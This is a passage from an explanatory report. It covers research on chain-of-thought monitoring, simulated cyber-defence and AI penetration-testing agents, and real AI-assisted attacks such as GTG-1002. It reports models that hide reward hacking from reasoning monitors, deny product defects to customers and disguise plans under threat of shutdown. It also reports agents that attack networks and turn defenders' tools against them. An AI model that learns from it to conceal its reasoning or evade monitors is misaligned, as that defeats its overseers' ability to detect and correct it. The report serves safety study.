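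*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps. This ability also improves as the model gets better at predicting text in pre-training. The second finding complicates the view that pre-training makes models resemble people and reinforcement learning gradually removes that resemblance, because a model that imitates human writing better has less need to write out its own reasoning.

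Half an hour of human thought is enough to decide to tell a lie or choose which password to steal, but not to plan an intrusion that lasts for days, so long operations should still leave traces in the text. However, a monitor could read several pages of sensible technical planning and still miss its purpose if the model settled on that purpose without writing anything.

Nobody seems to know yet whether unwritten reasoning follows human patterns. It doesn't have to be readable or take the form of sentences. But McGrath and colleagues found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, which was trained without human games, so unwritten reasoning might also converge on human concepts enough for some of it to be recognisable. Recognising it would require access to the model's internal activations, which a monitor that reads only text doesn't have.

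### Control over what gets written

A model that could work without writing out its reasoning may still write it out from habit, but a monitor can rely on this habit only if the model can't easily override it. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over their chains of thought. A model that can't keep a subject out of its reasoning will have trouble hiding a plan there.

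Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, says that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception with very strong control over its reasoning, and that nobody knew when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet. Pachocki and his co-authors have since found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can both increase this control. They call control and unwritten reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

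AISI's December results show the same trend. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do anything similar in normal use. If the difficulty with long texts persists, an agent that works for a week should be much easier to monitor through its reasoning than one that answers a single question. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

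Shortly before OpenAI released Astra, press reports about its reasoning technique started a public dispute among people who had signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. Pachocki, one of the signatories, replied to the critics that he wanted to keep confused reporting from starting a race towards models that can't be monitored (TNW, 2026).

### Penalising bad thoughts

Baker and colleagues showed that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to keep misbehaving while making the misbehaviour harder to detect in that reasoning. If a developer reduces the reward whenever a thought such as "Let's hack" appears, the model can recover the lost reward by cheating less or by mentioning the cheating less, and leaving out a few words is usually the smaller change.

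*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any production model. According to figures Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

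Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start and that the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves. The numbers then work out as follows:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Silent hacks quadrupled, while hacks with some mention fell by only about a tenth. The 61% fall must therefore come largely from the model writing less about each hack. A developer who tracked progress by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while hacking increased.

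Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But this was one small run, and a larger model could stop mentioning hacking at a quite different rate.

### Losing the reason without any penalty

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward is sensible, but several experiments suggest it isn't enough. Korbak and colleagues describe two ways training can still shape the reasoning indirectly. First, the same network weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers that look good can also teach the model to write reasoning that looks good. Second, developers read the reasoning to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, so over many training runs the hacks that survive are the ones the models didn't mention.

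Some evidence supports the first route. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hadida and colleagues in which supervising only a model's outputs led it to obscure its reasoning, including on tasks it hadn't been trained on. In their own theory paper, Anwar and colleagues found that a model's reasoning can become uninformative about cheating even without any pressure on the text.

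Training on documents can even teach a model to disguise its reasoning. Haskins and colleagues trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on invented documents that first taught it to hide product defects from customers. Further documents described a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and the threat of shutdown if the monitor caught the model planning to conceal something. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, and no reward depended on the reasoning.

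Anwar and colleagues reproduced the result with 200 new customer conversations. When there was a defect, the original model denied it in 0.7% of attempts and the retrained model in 55.6%. A monitor reading the retrained model's reasoning caught only 39.5% of those denials. If future agents imitate accounts of previous AI systems, a possibility raised earlier, published descriptions of monitors may teach some of them what to leave out of their written reasoning.

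Efforts to save money can also make written reasoning less readable and complete. Reasoning takes computing time, so developers reward models for keeping it short. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B this way and scored its reasoning with Emmons and colleagues' method, in which a language model rates each text from 0 to 4 for readability and for completeness. After a short run of 200 training steps, the combined score had fallen modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of difficult science questions, from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics, and from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broad knowledge test.

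Most of the damage in these newer experiments is omission. The models did not develop a private language, although Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which rewards for outcomes made language models drift away from readable English. The text stays fluent and a person can follow it, but it contains less useful information, like an employee's notes that describe only the harmless parts of the job. In terms of the earlier distinction, the reasoning is more like an honest employee's and less like a burglar's.

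Anwar and colleagues' theory includes a distinction similar to the one between unreadable and incomplete text. A monitor can fail because it can't predict from the reasoning what the agent will do, which they call the information gap, or because it predicts the action correctly but misjudges whether it is harmful, which they call elicitation error. An agent's resemblance to people helps with the information gap, because a monitor trained on human text reads ordinary language well but would read an invented code badly.

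They expect monitors of current models to fail more often through misjudgement than through an information gap, because these models aren't very good at hiding messages in innocent text. A monitor can understand every word of the reasoning and still be distracted by misleading excuses in it. If a model did develop a private code, a copy of the model would read it best because it would have no information gap, but the developer would then have to trust one copy to report on another.

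### Training the reasoning to be informative

If training can make reasoning less informative, it may also be able to make it more so. The theory paper starts from what a monitor can gain. Let X be the task, Z the written reasoning, O the output and Y whatever the monitor wants to know about the output, such as whether the code cheats. The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) is the average amount by which the reasoning reduces uncertainty about Y for an observer who already knows the task. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can raise the accuracy of the best possible monitor by at most

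√( 2 · I(Y; Z | X) )

At 0.005 nats of information, accuracy can improve by at most ten percentage points. For a yes-or-no question, guessing the more likely answer is already right at least half the time, so accuracy can never improve by more than 50 points. The limit exceeds 50 points above 0.125 nats, so it adds no further restriction there.

A developer can't train directly on I(Y; Z | X) without first deciding what Y is, and the most worrying misbehaviour may be something nobody thought to look for. The proposal is to train on the information that the reasoning gives about the output as a whole. This splits into two parts:

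I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The monitor needs the part with Y. The rest covers everything else that the reasoning reveals, such as the names of the variables in a program. Training could raise the total by raising only the rest, so informative reasoning is necessary for monitoring but doesn't guarantee it. A model could also raise the total by copying its output into its reasoning, though Anwar and colleagues didn't see this happen.

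Calculating the information exactly would mean considering every chain of thought the model might write, so the method estimates it from a group of attempts. The model tries the same task n times, producing reasoning zₖ and output oₖ each time. The reward for attempt i is

ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln [ (1/n) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ]

divided by the length of the output. The model first calculates how probable it finds its output after its own reasoning. It then does the same after the reasoning from each attempt in the group, and takes the average.

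Suppose the model makes four attempts, and the output of one has a probability of 40% after its own reasoning and 2%, 8% and 10% after the reasoning from the other three (the numbers are invented). The average is 15%, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.40/0.15), or 0.98. If the reasoning is boilerplate that could precede any output, all four probabilities are the same and the reward is zero. The model therefore gets a higher reward when its reasoning makes its output more likely than the reasoning from the other attempts does. Training doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one.

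The October paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, makes this a separate stage of training and adds two safeguards. It caps the reward for attempts that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. It also limits how much training may change the output that follows a given piece of reasoning. Without this limit, a model could score well by giving old phrases new private meanings. The reward for information changes only how the model writes its reasoning, and the limit applies only to how it writes its outputs.

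Anwar and colleagues tried this on three models with damaged reasoning. For the model trained to be brief, the new stage recovered 56% of the lost score on the science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% of the loss on the knowledge test and 24% on competition mathematics. The paper's abstract says the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability, which overstates the results on two of these three tests. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), a summary of the work for a general audience, says only that monitorability improved in all cases.

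The second model was a small one that had learned to cheat on programming exercises while hiding it from a monitor of its reasoning.

| | Cheats | Cheats the monitor catches | False alarms on other attempts | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| After, no limit on change | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| After, with the limit | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 48.6% |

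Before retraining, the monitor flagged other attempts twice as often as cheating ones, and about 85 cheats per 100 attempts went unnoticed. That number fell to about 17 with the full method and about 5 with the version without the limit. However, about 69% of attempts by the version without the limit were neither cheats nor correct solutions (last column), so it had mostly stopped passing even the visible tests.

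Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. Anwar and colleagues distinguish between revelation, in which the model behaves as before but its reasoning now exposes that behaviour, and replacement, in which both the reasoning and the behaviour change. Swapping reasoning between the damaged and retrained models showed that the gain in correct solutions came mainly from replacement. The damaged model could already write correct code after honest reasoning, and retraining made it reason honestly more often.

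Retraining had the best results for the model that had learned concealment from documents. The rate at which it denied product defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Undetected denials therefore fell from about 34 to fewer than 2 per 100 conversations about a defective product.

These are good results for a method that doesn't tell the model what the monitor is looking for. But the researchers had deliberately damaged all three models and knew how they had done it. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether the gains extend to stronger agents whose reasoning has degraded naturally, or survive later training that rewards evasion. The retrained models also tend to write more, which may raise the cost of running them. And the method can affect only the reasoning that a model does in text. An agent that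 plans for half an hour without writing could in principle satisfy the method by stating what it will do without saying why.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A readable explanation may still be false. People often give reasons for a decision that they made on other grounds. Similarly, Anwar and colleagues cite several studies in which language models left out things that had influenced their answer, or justified it after the fact.

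Researchers can test whether a passage in a model's chain of thought influenced its answer by cutting the finished chain off at successive points and letting the model continue many times from each. If adding a passage changes the probability of the original answer by more than ten percentage points, the passage probably influenced the result. Anwar and colleagues used this test, which Du and colleagues developed, and found at least one such passage in 41.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought on difficult science questions. The figure was 15% for a smaller model making moral judgements about everyday disputes.

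In most cases, no single passage made much difference. This doesn't prove that the written reasoning had no effect on the verdict. An argument can build up through many small steps, none of which passes the threshold, and if a question is easy for a model, it will give the same answer wherever someone cuts off its reasoning. Still, a monitor that reads a tidy moral argument from the smaller model should be cautious about assuming that the argument caused the verdict.

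Retraining for informative reasoning raised the 15% figure to 18% and the science figure to between 43% and 46%. Each of these numbers is uncertain by at least six points in either direction, so the gains are suggestive at best. The moral arguments also became nearly twice as long, which gave each more chances to contain an influential passage.

Another check compares the text with the model's internal activations. Anwar and colleagues gave monitors part of a model's reasoning about a harmful request and asked them to predict whether the reply would be unsafe. On one set of requests, two monitors that read the text were right 61% and 64% of the time, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. A simple statistical test on the activations was right 71% of the time. After retraining, the monitors reached 70% and 75%, and the activation test reached 80%. The activations held usable information about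 the reply that the monitors didn't get from the text, and retraining narrowed the difference only slightly.

However, a monitor only needs text that helps it predict harmful behaviour, and even a dishonest reason can do that. Suppose an agent writes "the administrator must have forgotten to give me access" just before it logs in with someone else's password. The sentence may be an excuse that had no influence on the decision, but an analyst can still infer from it that the agent knows it has no permission, and block the login.

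## Simulated networks and penetration tests: human, scripted and learned attackers

A company under attack from a stranger's agent can't read that agent's reasoning. The experiments closest to this situation put attackers and defenders on the same network, usually a simulated one. Researchers write one or two attackers that follow a fixed script and train a defender against them by reinforcement learning. They then test the defender against an attacker that wasn't used in training. If the new attacker does better than the scripted ones, the defender may have learned little beyond how to counter those scripts.

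Much of this work uses a simulator called CybORG and a 2022 public competition built on it, the second CAGE Challenge. The simulated company has only 13 machines in three zones, and the defender sees it as 52 ones and zeros, four per machine, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026). The attacker starts on an employee's computer and tries to disrupt an important server two zones away. Two scripts play this role. BLine has the network's layout from the start and takes the shortest route, while Meander takes over every machine in a zone before moving on. The defender can look for intruders, remove them, set up decoys or restore a machine to a clean state. It loses points for every machine the attacker holds and for every restoration, because restoring interrupts people's work.

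*Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) notes that CybORG takes all of the attacker's actions from ATT&CK. A learned attacker therefore can't invent techniques, and its strategy can be unlike a human's only in how it orders, times and combines existing ones. An agent like the one that sends a database out through a print server could not appear in these experiments.

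### An unfamiliar attacker that was worse at its job

Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (*Beyond CAGE*, 2022) entered six trained defenders in the competition, and one came second. They then tested all six against a slightly altered Meander. The original seldom returns to a machine it has already broken into. The altered version picks at random from all the machines it knows about, so it wastes turns on machines it still holds but also retakes some that the defender has cleaned. The table shows how many points some of these defenders and two simple baselines lost, on average, in a 100-step game.

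| Defender | Against Meander | Against altered Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Second-placed entry | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| Single tuned model | 22.8 | 37.5 |
| Two-level model | 57.9 | 42.1 |
| Simple rule that only restores machines | 192.6 | 175.2 |
| No defence | 972.4 | 794.0 |

The altered attacker was weaker, and the baselines lost fewer points to it, but five of the six trained defenders did 11% to 65% worse. This is good evidence that unfamiliarity alone can hurt a defender, though the trained defenders still lost far fewer points than the simple rule.

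A change unrelated to the attacker's strategy hurt the same six defenders more. When Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of two servers, the defenders lost 89% to 213% more points. They had evidently come to rely on many details that never changed in training, including the attacker's script. A renamed server wouldn't confuse an analyst who knows ATT&CK, so these results probably exaggerate how much a new strategy would hurt a human team.

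### New actions or new strategies?

Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, trained the attacker too. They used two strong defenders. CardiffUni, which won the 2022 competition, has a separate specialist for each attack script and estimates which script it is facing. KEEP is newer and learns a single general policy. In some scenarios, the attacker also gained the ability to flood a machine with traffic, break in more stealthily, or both.

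The results below are the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the important server. (They are not the share of games it won.)

| Actions available | Scripted attackers, either defender | Learned attacker against CardiffUni | Learned attacker against KEEP | Same attacker against retrained KEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| With flooding | 0% | 61% | 43% | 0% |
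| With stealth | 0% | 72% | 71% | 8% |
| With both | 0% | 67% | 63% | 0% |

Against CardiffUni, the learned attacker disrupted the server two thirds of the time using only the original actions, and adding the new ones made little difference. CardiffUni's design probably explains much of this. It works by recognising which of two known strategies an attacker is using, which leaves it vulnerable to an attacker that uses neither. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that CardiffUni mistook a slowed-down version of Meander for BLine, chose the wrong specialist and did very badly. KEEP did about as well against the slower Meander as it had before.

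KEEP stopped the learned attacker from reaching its goal until the attacker got new actions. With the original actions, learning still had some effect, since KEEP lost 42 points to the learned attacker and only 15 to 17 to the scripts.

The stealth action would help any attacker. The simulated monitoring detects an ordinary break-in 95% of the time and a stealthy one 10% of the time. If each detection is independent, an intruder that has to break into two machines would go unnoticed 0.25% of the time with the ordinary action and 81% of the time with the stealthy one. KEEP lost the same number of points to the scripted attackers in all four scenarios, so they apparently never used the new actions. A script that used stealth might also have beaten KEEP. No such script was tested, so it is unclear how much of the 71% came from learning a strategy and how much from the stealth action.

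The learned attacker's strategy also came partly from people. With the competition's original reward, the attacker managed only 3% against CardiffUni with the original actions, and no more than 24% in any scenario. It reached 66% once Potteiger and colleagues rewarded it for each stage of an intrusion. In the scenarios with flooding, they rewarded it for flooding at least three machines as a distraction, then for breaking into a server in the middle zone, then for reaching and disrupting the final server. This fits the earlier point that training can reach an improbable strategy if it rewards the steps along the way. But because people wrote the plan that the agent learned to carry out, the experiment is a weak test of what agents would come up with by themselves.

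Retraining worked very well, and KEEP lost only a few points against the old scripts. However, Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained KEEP against the attacker it had just trained on, and didn't train a new attacker against it, as a determined opponent would do next. In the terms used earlier, the defender had obtained the attacker's distribution, A, and could look for it directly. A hospital could do the same after a first attack if it survived and worked out what had happened.

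### A faster attacker leaves less evidence

In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) modelled a larger network of 37 virtual machines. They trained two defenders against scripted attackers that explored the network by random, breadth-first or depth-first search. They compared these defenders with a simple rule that shuts off any part of the network that raises an alert. All the defenders did considerably worse against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

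Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation this time, because the simple rule, which had never been trained on any attacker, also did worse. The learned attacker was better, averaging −301 points on networks it had never seen, while the best searcher averaged −717. It lost one point for each attempt that gained nothing, so it learned to waste few moves. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that it did more damage because it preferred a quicker route with fewer observable steps.

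The learned attacker's reward didn't depend on whether it was detected, and its training didn't include a defender. It became harder to detect as a side effect of becoming efficient, as the theory predicts when reward favours fewer steps. Developers therefore can't rule out stealthier agents just by never rewarding stealth. But the learned attacker may well have been more human-like than the ones it replaced, because a human intruder who wants particular data goes to where it is kept instead of trying every machine in order. The experiment compares an attacker that pursues a goal with attackers that don't, so it provides little evidence about how an attacker with non-human strategies would compare with a human one.

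False alarms mattered at least as much as the choice of attacker. Against the mechanical searchers, with perfect alerts, the simple rule cut losses from an attack by 92% compared with no defence. When Nyberg and colleagues made 1% of possible alerts false and hid 1% of real ones, the rule cut losses by only 24%, and the best trained defender cut them by 26%. The simulated network had about 260 things to watch, so a 1% false-alarm rate produced two or three false alerts at every step. They estimated a rate of 3.3% on the more realistic network that the simulation copies, with simulated users at work. False alarms there also cluster around certain machines and events, whereas the simulator spreads them evenly. They haven't yet tested the agents on that network.

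All this evidence comes from a small field. Researchers have studied learned attackers much less than learned defenders, according to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026). Learned defenders are themselves still experimental. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) reports no known defender in production use whose responses came from reinforcement learning.

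### Agents and professionals on a real network

Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten testers and a set of AI agents do this on a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Their own system, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to helper agents. The score reflected how serious each weakness was and how much skill it took to find and exploit.

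| Participant | Weaknesses reported | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

One version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and cost $59 an hour. The paper's summary compares $18 an hour with $60 for a professional, but the $18 figure is for a different version, which used only GPT-5. Agents that ran the same models in simpler software did much worse, so an agent's ability depends a good deal on the software around the model. The models were from 2025, and current ones would presumably do better.

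Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS behaved much like the human testers. Both scanned the network, picked a target, probed it, exploited what they found and started again, and ATT&CK covers the techniques they used. Some of the resemblance may come from the designers, who based a second version on a comparison of the agent with one of the strongest professionals.

ARTEMIS and the professionals differed mostly in rhythm and tools. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately sent a helper to investigate, with up to eight working at a time. One professional noted a promising server and never went back to it. The best professionals tended to use a weakness to get further in, while ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on, sometimes missing a worse problem on the same machine. It also made mistakes that a person looking at a screen wouldn't, such as taking a failed login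 for a successful one because the server's reply began with a code that means "OK".

ARTEMIS's most distinctive success had a similarly mundane cause. Six of the ten professionals broke into a newer model of a management server, but none got into an older one, because their browsers refused to open its page. ARTEMIS worked from the command line and got in. The idea behind the attack was ordinary, though a defender might think it strange that an intruder had reached a machine that none of the professionals had broken into.

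*AEGIS* (2026), which compares other testing agents with what skilled people would typically do, also found differences that look more like poor judgement than new strategy. One agent dismissed an approach because a version number didn't match, when a person would have quickly tried it. An agent whose connection kept dropping broke in again each time instead of setting up a stable one. Repeating the break-in gives a monitor several chances to notice it, but better models are likely to stop making this mistake.

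The university study can't show whether the agents were easier to catch, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues don't report how often the network's defences flagged each participant. Those counts would have been very useful, although with only ten professionals the comparison would have been rough.

### One model playing five hacking groups

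Hacking groups have habits, so analysts often try to work out who is behind an intrusion partly from the techniques used. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents would confuse these analysts. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and usually state-backed hacking group. The paper's lead authors work for a company that makes security AI. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions based on ATT&CK's pages about five groups, including Russia's Sandworm and North Korea's Lazarus. Imitating each group in turn, the model attacked two practice networks, each defended by two AI defenders in separate runs, for a total of 20 runs.

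The agent started by scanning, looking for network services and guessing passwords, whichever group it was playing. Differences between the groups appeared only later, and only on the simpler network, where the agent got far enough for them to show. In eight of the ten runs on that network, it turned one of the defender's security tools against the defender, although none of the five profiles called for this. These runs all used the same model, software and network, so the experiment can't show whether this was a tendency of the model or the obvious move for any intruder.

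On the simpler network, between 55% and 80% of the techniques the agent used appeared in the official profile of the group it was imitating. Balassone and colleagues say that an analyst could plausibly mistake the agent for the real group, but the figure doesn't establish this, because many groups share techniques. The paper doesn't report how well the agent imitating Lazarus matched the other four profiles, which would be the useful comparison. The agent also used at most about a third of the profile techniques that were possible on the network, and it left out much of what makes these groups hard to catch, such as encrypting communications and covering their tracks.

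Imitation can still make attribution less reliable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst gives a group a 20% chance of being responsible for an intrusion. She then finds a technique that the group uses in 60% of its intrusions and other attackers use in 5% of theirs, which raises the probability to 75%. If a quarter of the other attackers run agents instructed to imitate the group, and these agents use the technique as often as the group does, other attackers now use it in about 19% of intrusions. Finding it then raises the probability only to 44%. The shared opening techniques don't help identify the attacker even without imitation, because they fit every suspect equally.

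The shared habits mostly make monitoring easier, because one set of rules can catch many agents if they begin their attacks the same way whoever sends them. Defenders most often detected the agent through its scanning and password guessing. But the defenders on the simpler network noticed seven of the ten attacks and still lost machines in all ten. In the run with the quickest detection, after about eight minutes, the agent went on to take over every machine. On the other network, strict barriers between zones stopped nearly everything, including an attack that the defender never noticed. Changing default passwords before the attack helped more than noticing it quickly.

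Investigators may find it easier to identify the software behind an attack than the group. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) is about recognising which model an attacker is using and which program is running it. It describes earlier decoy systems containing hidden instructions, which an attacking agent may read and obey, revealing that it is an AI. But agents can learn to avoid such traps. One testing agent recognised publicly available decoys 19% of the time by itself and 97% of the time when its instructions listed what to look for. Knowing the model wouldn't identify the attacker, because many people use the same one. Investigators might still learn which company to ask for account records, unless the attacker was running a downloaded copy of the model on his own machines.

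## Records of real attacks that used AI

In the experiments so far, agents attacked practice networks or a university that had agreed to the test. Criminals and state hackers use AI in real attacks, and the companies that supply the models can sometimes see their requests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's longer account of its June study, compared the activity of 832 banned accounts with ATT&CK.

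### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic banned these accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards had flagged some of them, and the company's analysts had investigated. The study leaves out other accounts banned in the same period because Anthropic did not know their activity in enough detail.

For each account, the researchers summarized the activity, extracted the techniques the summary described and gave each one its ATT&CK label. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques (counting sub-techniques) and all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time. Those techniques make up nearly three fifths of the entries for company networks and phones, judging by the size of the version MITRE released in April.

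Most people wanted help before an attack, or help with tools for one.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or information | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Weakening the victim's defences | 55% |
| Moving between machines in a network | 6.5% |

The password thief from the opening example belongs in the last row, with only 54 accounts.

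Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage the activity did or could do. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Because this score adds them instead, someone who has built working malware gets a substantial score even before there is a known victim. The score is meant to show which cases deserve attention, and it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

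The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more people using Claude for work inside a victim's network.

### Familiar techniques

All 13,873 observations fitted existing ATT&CK categories. The mix of techniques also stayed fairly stable. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the changes Guru and colleagues report are modest, such as 8.9% more searching for valid accounts and 8.6% less phishing. Models improved a great deal that year, so one might expect a bigger shift if they were quickly moving attackers away from human methods.

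THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises research released around the Black Hat security conference in August, which similarly found that AI was making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the methods defenders already faced. Jones (2026), in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*, reported another attack that used AI in November.

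### GTG-1002

The account with the highest score belonged to an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025, calls GTG-1002, and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report on detecting attacks by AI agents, write that the operation targeted around thirty organisations at once and that AI agents did 80–90% of the work.

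GTG-1002 scored 100, the maximum, although it used 30 techniques under 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues say the difference lay in how the attackers used the model. The attackers had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let it run ordinary penetration-testing tools. The agent carried out one stage after another, from scouting the target to extracting data, and decided what to do next and which data to take. People stepped in only at a few key moments. ATT&CK had entries for the individual steps, but none for an AI that chained them together by itself.

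Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques used correlated only weakly with the risk score, at 0.27, and accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. The correlation for skill was similar, at 0.28, after the researchers took the skill component out of the score. Skilled people also used only slightly more techniques. The most skilled averaged about 20 and the least skilled about 16, according to Anthropic's shorter write-up. A security team that judged intruders by the number of techniques they used would therefore often misjudge which one posed the greater risk.

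The correlation may understate the real relationship, because random differences in how long analysts investigated each account would weaken it. An account they investigated for a month will probably have a longer summary, and so a longer list of techniques, than one they investigated for a day.

The claim about orchestration is partly circular. The risk score includes the model's contribution to the harm, so an operation in which the model did most of the work would score highly almost by definition. Guru and colleagues found that dropping technical skill from the score barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't address the circularity. The claim also depends heavily on one operation. They have broader support for a simpler marker of risk, which is whether an account used Claude to move between machines. The 54 accounts that did so scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole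 group.

GTG-1002 is also weaker evidence of alien strategies than the missing entry might suggest. Human intruders have always chained steps together, and scouting, breaking in, moving through the network and taking data is their usual sequence. The operation differed in who chose the next step, how fast the work went and how many victims the attackers could handle at once. By the definitions used here, it was human-like, and a defender who recognised one stage could have made a reasonable guess about the next.

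She might have had little time to use that guess. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite figures from the security company Palo Alto Networks showing that, in the fastest quarter of attacks, data left the victim's network four times as quickly in 2025 as a year earlier. They present this as a sign of how AI helps attackers, but the figure covers attacks in general and doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI.

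Part of the resemblance may also have come from people. The attackers chose the targets and supplied tools that human testers had written, and an agent with standard tools will tend to use standard techniques. People stepped in at only a few key moments, but those could have settled the strategy, so the agent's 80–90% share of the work may overstate its share of the important decisions. GTG-1002 is therefore weaker evidence of what an agent would choose by itself than an intrusion with no human director, such as the one into Hugging Face in July 2026.

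### What a catalogue match is worth

The perfect match rate doesn't show that AI-assisted attackers behave like human ones. Guru and colleagues described behaviour for which ATT&CK had no entry, yet every observation matched, so they can't have counted that behaviour among the observations. The rate would have been 100% whether unlisted behaviour was rare or common. The experiment in which GPT-4o had to assign every attack prompt to one of 35 known tactics had the same flaw.

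The value of a match depends on how often alien behaviour would get one too. Suppose an analyst thinks that a given action is equally likely to be human-like or alien, and that 98% of human-like actions get an ATT&CK label. (These numbers are invented.)

| Share of alien actions that also get a label | Probability that a labelled action is human-like |
|---|---|
| 90% | 52% |
| 20% | 83% |

An analyst learns very little from a match if the method finds a label for nearly everything. A match becomes informative when labellers can answer "none of these" and sometimes do.

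ATT&CK's categories are also broad enough to include very strange behaviour, so an action can fit a category and still match none of a company's detection rules. The agent that sends the customer database out through a print server would probably fall under Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol. That label would help an analyst understand what the agent was doing once she had noticed it. But a rule written for the usual versions of this technique, such as one that looks for mail traffic on an unusual port, would miss the print server.

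The labels also leave out order and timing. Accounts have 16.7 observations on average, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques, so each observation seems to record only that an account used a technique, regardless of how often or at what stage. According to the theory, heavy reinforcement learning should change the order, timing and tools of an attack more than its techniques. These counts would hardly show such changes if they had already happened.

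The study also includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and understood well enough to describe, and both steps are probably easier when the activity is familiar. Suppose that 10% of the people misusing a model follow alien strategies. The company catches half of the human-like accounts and a tenth of the alien ones, then documents 60% of the human-like accounts it catches and 30% of the alien ones. Only 1.1% of the documented accounts would then be alien, or about nine out of 832. These rates are also invented, but it is hard to dispute that this selection makes alien strategies look rarer than they are.

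Finally, people ran these accounts, and most used Claude to write malware or for other support work. When someone asks for a program that steals passwords, the record mainly reflects that person's idea of how to commit a crime. Even the stability over the year may show only that criminals kept wanting the same things.

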